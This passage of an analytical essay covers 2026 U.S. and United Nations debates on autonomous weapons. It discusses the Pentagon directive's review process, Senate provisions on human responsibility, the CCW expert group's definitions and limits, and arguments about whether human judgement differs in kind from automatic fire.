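A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth about the danger of a hurried update. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by restricting American use of their bases and airspace (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). An enemy who understood this could manipulate a weapon into causing such an incident, for example by sending a boat full of civilians towards an uncrewed vessel with an automatic gun. Gallego requested answers to six questions by 26 June. One was how the new directive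 would prevent friendly fire involving either weapons that attack targets or software that only recommends them.

Others also want the revision to deal with such software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the programs that combine sensor data and select targets, as well as the drone or missile. The Tornado accident, which began with a computer's false identification, supports this argument. But a broader definition might cover so many programs that senior officials could not review them all properly. Just Security prefers a narrower update that clarifies the existing classes and where new uses of AI belong.

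### "Ultimate human responsibility" in the Senate

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee also proposed turning parts of the directive into law through the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The weapons would need:

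- a way for operators to supervise them and to intervene or stop them
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

The text largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. It also drew on Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described Kelly's aim as keeping lethal force under human authority. Senator Adam Schiff proposed separate design and safety requirements in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026).

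"Ultimate human responsibility" would not require a person to approve every shot either. A captain who activates an automatic rule is already responsible if the system destroys a friendly jet that nobody chose to shoot at. The committee's practical additions are more useful. Records of how a weapon selected its target would help investigators; those who investigated the Vincennes could not recover what its senior officers had selected on their displays. The committee also wanted a central record of failures and near misses, which could show things outsiders currently cannot know, such as how often an automatic system almost fires at a friendly aircraft.

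The same text would put the existing review process into law and require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure the weapons work as expected. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The testing requirement would be much less useful if the office could not afford to carry it out.

The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to include robust safeguards in the final act. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, but its announcement did not mention the June provisions. The House published a version the same day, and Aviation Week reported in *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*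 (2026) that the two chambers had not settled all their differences.

It is therefore uncertain whether the wording on human responsibility has survived, and it was not yet law on that date. One section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is titled "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels". The title alone does not show whether the section deals with navigation, weapons or both.

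### Faster fielding or careful review

The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy while competitors deployed autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. Jamming strengthens this argument, because a weapon that has to wait for a distant operator's permission may be useless against an enemy who can block the signal. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia began using the V2U drone in February 2025, and Just Security reports that the drone can select and attack targets without a radio link.

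Drones also create pressure to decide faster on buying defensive weapons, since delay may leave crews and bases exposed to attacks that a new system could have stopped. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that in November Hegseth issued a corrected version of recent guidance, which was meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

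This is a good argument for faster purchasing, but it does little to justify abolishing the senior review. Supervised weapons that protect ships or bases from sudden drone attacks are already exempt, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for other weapons in an emergency. Relaxing the review would mainly speed up the approval of weapons outside the exemptions, such as those that search for targets to attack.

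The record of mistakes is a stronger argument for careful testing than for the senior review. Patriot was defending bases and troops in 2003, so its automatic mode might well qualify for the exemption under the present rules. Testers had already found that it tended to mistake aircraft for missiles, so another senior review would have helped only if the official had insisted on a repair. For weapons used in self-defence, the most important safeguards are therefore realistic tests, trained operators and displays that reveal faults, all of which the exemption leaves in place. A revision that shortened the tests to field these weapons sooner would be more dangerous to friendly pilots than one that only removed the senior review.

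## The United Nations talks and the arguments over human judgement

The Pentagon's directive binds only the American armed forces. Governments are discussing the nearest international counterpart under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, and in 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement.

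The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. France and Portugal reminded other delegations in the last week of talks that the report is not a treaty, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). It still matters to captains and tank commanders, because governments will probably start from it when they write rules.

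### No exception for defensive weapons

Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology "operating together". Together they must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without the operator intervening. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and criticises the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

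Shortly before the adoption, the group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how delegates had understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose its makers designed it for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

The definition therefore doesn't exempt a weapon that only defends a ship or a tank. The Pentagon takes nearly the opposite approach. Its directive classifies a weapon by its intended use and excuses most supervised defences of crewed platforms from senior review. Under paragraph 25, Aegis seems to count as autonomous even while its crew has it set to manual, because it could fire by itself in Auto-Special. Phalanx seems to count too, because in automatic mode it can fire at an aircraft with people aboard.

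Trophy is a harder case because its target is a grenade or missile. But In den Bosch said that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement, and fragments from an interception can kill someone standing near the tank. On that reading, the definition covers Trophy too. Whatever governments agree about human control would then apply to all of these weapons, though the definition does not make any of them unlawful.

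The Chair also explained that people have chosen the targets if they picked out a particular formation while planning or carrying out the attack. The system has chosen them if people named only a category of targets and left the system to select which objects in that category to attack. An Auto-Special rule against low, fast contacts from the north-west therefore leaves the choice of targets to the system, and the Pentagon's directive classifies such a rule the same way.

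Sari mainly objects that the definition may cover too much. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that a weapon could do without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The adopted wording could include any sensor that might feed information to an autonomous weapon, and governments might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon. That would be a burden, but there is a case for the wider scope, because the equipment faults behind the Gettysburg's mistake were in systems for identifying aircraft and sharing data, not in the missiles.

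### How much control, and at what moment

Many governments and campaigners wanted the standard to be "meaningful human control". The term has no agreed definition, but its supporters usually mean that a person knows enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to make a real decision, can prevent the attack, and is accountable for the result. The experts' drafts had already replaced it with "human judgment and control", which Belgium called a compromise. In the final week the Chair reversed the order to "control and human judgment".

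Delegates argued at length over the word order (United Nations, 2026). Israel preferred the new version because the old one made it easy to think that someone had to keep controlling the weapon while it operated. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it might include a machine's control of itself, but the new order remained.

Ireland proposed that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon system's operation. Singapore replied that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which its operator can no longer stop the attack, though an autonomous weapon might still be able to abort it by itself.

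Norway thought Singapore had misread the proposal. In Norway's view, people need to be able to apply a judgement to the system whenever the law requires them to make one. For example, a captain who learns that a friendly helicopter is about to take off must be able to put Phalanx on standby, but does not need to be able to recall a burst already fired. This reading answers Singapore well, because it requires nothing impossible in the last seconds but does not let a captain ignore new information in the hours before.

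A draft of paragraph 36 would have required less. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the use of the weapon would comply with the law. Pakistan pointed out that a commander could make this determination in good faith and then have no means of limiting what the weapon did. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado shows that this worry is realistic, because even a very careful commander would still have lacked the data link and the IFF codes.

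Sri Lanka opposed the word "indirectly", arguing that it could allow programming before a mission to replace human control. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out Trophy, whose crew can only make decisions beforehand. But Sri Lanka also accepted that real operations might call for indirect control, and it welcomed attempts at a compromise.

Türkiye made the clearest statement about self-defence in the last hours. It understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, "including for self-protection and navigation", within limits that a person has already authorised. Judging by the earlier drafts, that paragraph is the provision against a system materially changing its own mission without a person's approval. On Türkiye's reading, Aegis could fire at anything that met the captain's criteria but could not widen the criteria. No delegation disputed the statement at that meeting,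 but this does not establish that the group shared Türkiye's understanding.

The report may offer little guidance for the frigate in peacetime. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting later in September that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law "applicable in armed conflict", according to another United Nations transcript. Many of the hardest self-defence decisions come before armed conflict begins, when a captain has to judge hostile intent. Rules based on the law of war would be much less useful to that captain than the rules of engagement.

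### Limits on targets, area and duration

The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) would require states to make sure that people can anticipate and control a weapon's effects. One way it sets out is to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the system can carry out by itself.

A destroyer's captain could apply all four limits to an Auto-Special rule. The rule might cover only low-flying missiles, only within 20 nautical miles to the north-west and only for the next ten minutes. The computer might also have to stop after four engagements until someone renewed its permission. This last limit would have stopped a faulty system from shooting down one friendly aircraft after another. It could also leave the ship undefended against a fifth missile, so the captain would have to allow for a large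 attack when setting the number.

By the final week, the Chair had removed the limit on the number of engagements from the draft. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and spoke as an observer, wanted the limit restored. Norway argued that making a system stop for new permission is a very practical way to keep its actions in line with what the commander intended. China wanted to remove the limits on duration and area as well, because it found them too restrictive, and keep only the limit on types of targets.

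The ICRC also asked that automatic fire be limited to objects that are military "by nature". A missile or tank is military by nature, whereas a house or fishing boat becomes a lawful target only through its use. A computer can recognise a missile or tank from the object itself, but to identify a house or boat as a target it would need information about what people are doing with it. The restriction would still allow Phalanx and Trophy to intercept munitions, but it would rule out a gun that automatically fires at speedboats because one of them might carry a bomb.

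None of the drafts set a limit in miles or minutes. The ICRC thought this made them easy to accept, since they described what armed forces already do with existing autonomous weapons. Without such a limit, a captain who leaves an automatic rule active for a week beside an air corridor could also claim to have limited its duration.

The wording kept changing until the last day. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The drafts are therefore a better guide to what governments disagreed about than to what each finally accepted.

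### What governments and the Red Cross want

Most of the argument is about whether the existing law of war is enough. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of the group that wants a binding protocol. The table combines JURIST's account with what delegates said in September.

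| Delegation | New binding rules? | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes | People must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects |
| Austria | Yes | People must always remain in control |
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms | People apply the law through the chain of command and intervene where feasible |
| Russia | No, existing law applies fully | Important, but each state should choose its form |
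| Israel | No, existing law is sufficient | Design, planning and activation may be enough |
| China | Supports developing rules by consensus | Should be central, but without set limits on area or time |

The United States opposes a treaty but accepts that the law already restricts how forces use these weapons. In September the American delegate said that the law always requires forces attacking with them to have a responsible chain of command, assess the expected effects and take steps to limit harm to civilians. The delegate also criticised a draft under which people only "can" limit a weapon's effects, arguing that they must do so whenever the law requires it.

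The United States would add the words "to the extent feasible" to any duty to suspend or cancel an attack. That is realistic for a tank crew with less than half a second to act. But the same words could excuse a navy that never gave its operators a display good enough for them to spot a mistake. Their effect depends on whether "feasible" refers to the equipment a crew has or the equipment it could have had.

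Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Letting each state decide the form of control would suit governments whether or not they have careful procedures.

The ICRC's position is closer to military practice than the word "control" suggests. It agreed with several governments that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, only over its effects in a specific attack. A captain who has checked the airspace before activating Phalanx could meet that test. The ICRC is stricter when people are the target, and its blog article *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on using autonomous weapons against them. Such a ban would have to settle whether a gun that selects a boat has also selected the people in it, a question the Pentagon left open by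 using the word "materiel".

Campaigners want more, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, whatever term governments use for that control. It also objected that a draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable and explainable to the people responsible. That requirement would matter on ships, since the Aegis operators Montgomery interviewed did not fully understand how their automatic rules interacted. The adopted report includes a weaker version, according to In den Bosch's summary, under which people must be able to understand how a weapon will behave in different circumstances.

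### The decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, at the end of a conference to review the convention, the member states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

The states put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or voluntary guidance. The experts are to recommend one or the other once they have a draft. The states also did not settle how much control a person must have, or whether defensive weapons deserve separate treatment.

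Support for going further had been growing. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft of the time a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of states supporting a binding instrument in November at 98, though JURIST describes them as states that support one or are open to negotiating one.

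Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The group's task is now to write an instrument, not only to discuss its elements, but the governments that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a treaty in 2028. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it. For at least several years, national rules of engagement will matter more to a captain in the Red Sea than anything agreed in Geneva.

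### The case for a difference in kind

The dispute over wording stems from the belief that giving authority to a commander and giving it to a machine are different kinds of act, even when the results are similar. A government that lets a captain fire without asking has moved the decision to another person, but on this view a captain who switches on an automatic mode has moved it to something that cannot decide. The argument rests on the premises that legal duties belong to people, that a commander can doubt and refuse in ways that preset criteria do not allow, and that a commander can be held responsible.

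### Legal duties belong to people

Hardly anyone at the Geneva talks disputed the first premise, that the law of war imposes duties on states and on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. A computer, like a mine, cannot obey or break that law.

The premise shows that a machine cannot hold self-defence authority, but not that a person must judge each target, because the captain who activates the machine is still a person with legal duties. Strictly speaking, the captain is using Aegis as a weapon, though in an unusual way, and has delegated nothing to it. Governments that defend automatic fire can therefore fully accept the premise.

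This argument is stronger when applied to the chain of command. A captain who passes authority to a watch officer adds a second person with legal duties. If the captain orders a shot at an aircraft that both know to be an airliner, the watch officer must refuse, and cannot rely on the order as a defence. Passing the same task to a computer removes that second person. Norway also argued that attackers have a legal duty to take constant care and to reassess as circumstances change, and that only a person can owe that duty after the weapon is active.

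### Doubt, refusal and context

Scharre served as an Army Ranger before he worked on the Pentagon's directive. In *Army of None* he recalls a girl of five or six who circled his sniper team in Afghanistan with a few goats, apparently to report the team's position to the Taliban. He thinks the law of war would have allowed the team to shoot her because she was taking part in the fighting, but nobody suggested it. A machine programmed to fire at every lawful target would have killed her, unless its designers had anticipated that children might act as scouts.

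The closest example at sea is Commander Carlson of the USS Sides. He was convinced that the airliner was no threat by facts that no one had listed for him.

But people do not always use this ability. On the Vincennes, an officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, which is the kind of doubt the premise relies on, and Rogers fired about two minutes later. The crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained not to doubt. A captain with 37 seconds to launch an interceptor may have time to doubt but not to find anything out, and a tank crew facing a grenade has no time for either. The premise describes a valuable ability that people can use when they have time, information and the right training, but it is false in some of the situations where armed forces most want automatic fire.

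Technology may weaken this premise further. Phalanx applies three fixed tests, and an Auto-Special rule contains only the conditions that a crew has entered. Newer AI models can weigh evidence that nobody specified in advance, and one could in principle ask an aircraft carrier whether all its jets had landed. If such a system proved reliable in combat, its defenders could argue that it also doubts and reads context. The case for a difference in kind would then depend on the other two premises.

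### Command responsibility and ordinary accountability

People often use "command responsibility" for the general idea that the captain answers for the ship. In international criminal law the term is much narrower. It makes commanders guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit, even if the commanders did not order them. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor has to prove all of the following:

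- The commander's forces committed a crime such as deliberately attacking civilians.
- The commander had effective control over them.
- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or about to.
- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, or to punish it or refer it to the authorities.

Ordinary military accountability does not require a crime. A navy can reprimand captains, remove them from command or end their careers because the crew was badly trained or the captain chose the wrong watch officer. Brindel lost his career even though nobody on the Stark had fired at anyone.

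This distinction matters for automatic weapons because a computer cannot commit a crime. It has no intentions, and most war crimes require intent. If Aegis shoots down an airliner by itself, there is no guilty subordinate and so no command responsibility in the strict sense. A prosecutor would have to show that the captain personally committed a crime, for example by activating a rule knowing that airliners would meet its conditions. One reason Sri Lanka gave for insisting on human judgement is that it becomes very hard to hold a commander liable for an algorithm's failure.

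The gap is real but smaller than it sounds, because a watch officer who honestly mistakes an airliner for a fighter usually commits no war crime either, and the captain then has no command responsibility for that shot. People made every decision in the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, which killed 290 people, and no one faced criminal punishment. Automatic fire removes the possibility of a guilty subordinate, which matters most for deliberate or reckless killings. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or an automatic system fires.

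The third premise therefore depends mostly on ordinary accountability, which has been uneven. Rogers received a medal, Schmidt received a fine and a reprimand, and the Navy has not disclosed what happened to those who fired on the two jets from the Truman. Even so, investigators could question these men or examine their recorded words, and could ask whether a reasonable officer would have shared their beliefs. With Phalanx, investigators could ask that only about the person who switched the gun on or the engineers, not about the gun itself.

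### People misjudge under stress

Most of the disasters at issue, including those involving the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, were human errors. If human judgement fails just when armed forces need it, insisting on it looks like preferring human mistakes because they are familiar.

Defenders of human judgement can reply that stress affects a decision made in seconds far more than one made in advance. This supports letting a computer handle incoming missiles under criteria that a rested crew has tested, but it is a poor reason to let the computer judge hostile intent, because the crew would have to foresee every innocent explanation for an aircraft's behaviour. Human errors also tend to be confined to one crew. Carlson was watching the same aircraft as Rogers and did not make the same mistake. Two ships with the same software and the same rule would both have fired if the airliner had met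 the rule's conditions for each of them.

The reply has limits, since people who share bad information also make the same mistake. The command centre near Karbala and two Patriot batteries all mistakenly believed there was a missile.

### Machines may identify targets better

In an invented example, a navy's crews meet ten real missiles and 10,000 friendly or civilian aircraft over several years. If the crews miss one missile in ten and wrongly fire at one aircraft in 2,000, one missile gets through and they shoot at five aircraft by mistake. A computer that misses one missile in 100 and wrongly fires at one aircraft in 10,000 would probably stop all ten missiles and would shoot at one aircraft by mistake. If real figures were similar, keeping people in charge would mean four more mistaken attacks for the sake of a principle, and the people aboard those aircraft would have good reason to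 object.

No public evidence shows that any existing system performs so well, and the Aegis radar's error rate is secret. An enemy will also look for ways to deceive the computer and reuse those that work, so test results may not hold for long in a war.

A navy could also use a computer's better identification as a veto and leave the decision to shoot with a person. A program that blocked the firing key when a contact was climbing along an air route and sending a civilian code could have interrupted Rogers. He could have overridden it, but he would have had to notice why it had blocked the key. Such a veto might delay a justified shot if an enemy disguised an attack as an airliner, but it would use the computer's accuracy while still letting a person doubt the target and hold fire. When a person has no time to act, a veto does not help, and a computer that identifies contacts better than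 a person should probably fire.

### Automatic fire as a decision made in advance

According to the United Nations transcript, Israel argued in Geneva that a person has already made the critical judgement once personnel have determined the specific target. Extending this argument to a captain's automatic rule removes the sharp line between person and machine. A captain who orders a gunner to shoot at any missile from the north-west has made the same decision as one who enters that instruction in a computer, and the shot carries out the captain's decision in both cases.

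The extension goes too far, because the captain has chosen a category of target and not a specific one. A gunner who recognised a friendly jet would understand that the order did not cover it, but the computer can only apply the rule.

Still, the objection shows that the difference in kind is not enough to decide which weapons to allow. Someone who believes in that difference should care most about the limits on duration, area and the number of engagements, because those limits determine how much of the decision a person has made. In practice, the dispute over them therefore matters more than the order of the words "control" and "judgment".

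### Responsibility of the person who activates the weapon

The last objection is that someone is still accountable for automatic fire, because somebody switched it on. The draft that governments discussed in March already stated that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed that sentence. Armed forces already hold a captain responsible for a shot that the watch officer fires while the captain is asleep, so they can also hold a captain responsible when the computer fires in the captain's absence.

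That works if the captain could roughly predict what the weapon would do. A captain who activates a rule without checking whether friendly jets are returning deserves the blame for shooting one down. But if the manufacturer has misdescribed the software, or a new version has changed how it classifies contacts, blaming the captain would not identify the person who made the mistake. Belgium warned of a similar case, in which someone working for a manufacturer might approve a change to a weapon's mission. It wanted only a person operating the system to be able to approve such a change.

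A captain can question a watch officer beforehand, knows how the officer has behaved under pressure, and can expect the officer to speak up if an order seems wrong. If the officer makes a serious mistake, the two can fairly share the blame according to what each knew. If a computer makes the mistake, all the blame falls on the captain, the engineers and the officials who approved the weapon, because the computer cannot share it. Each of them can plausibly blame the others unless their government has decided beforehand who is responsible for what.
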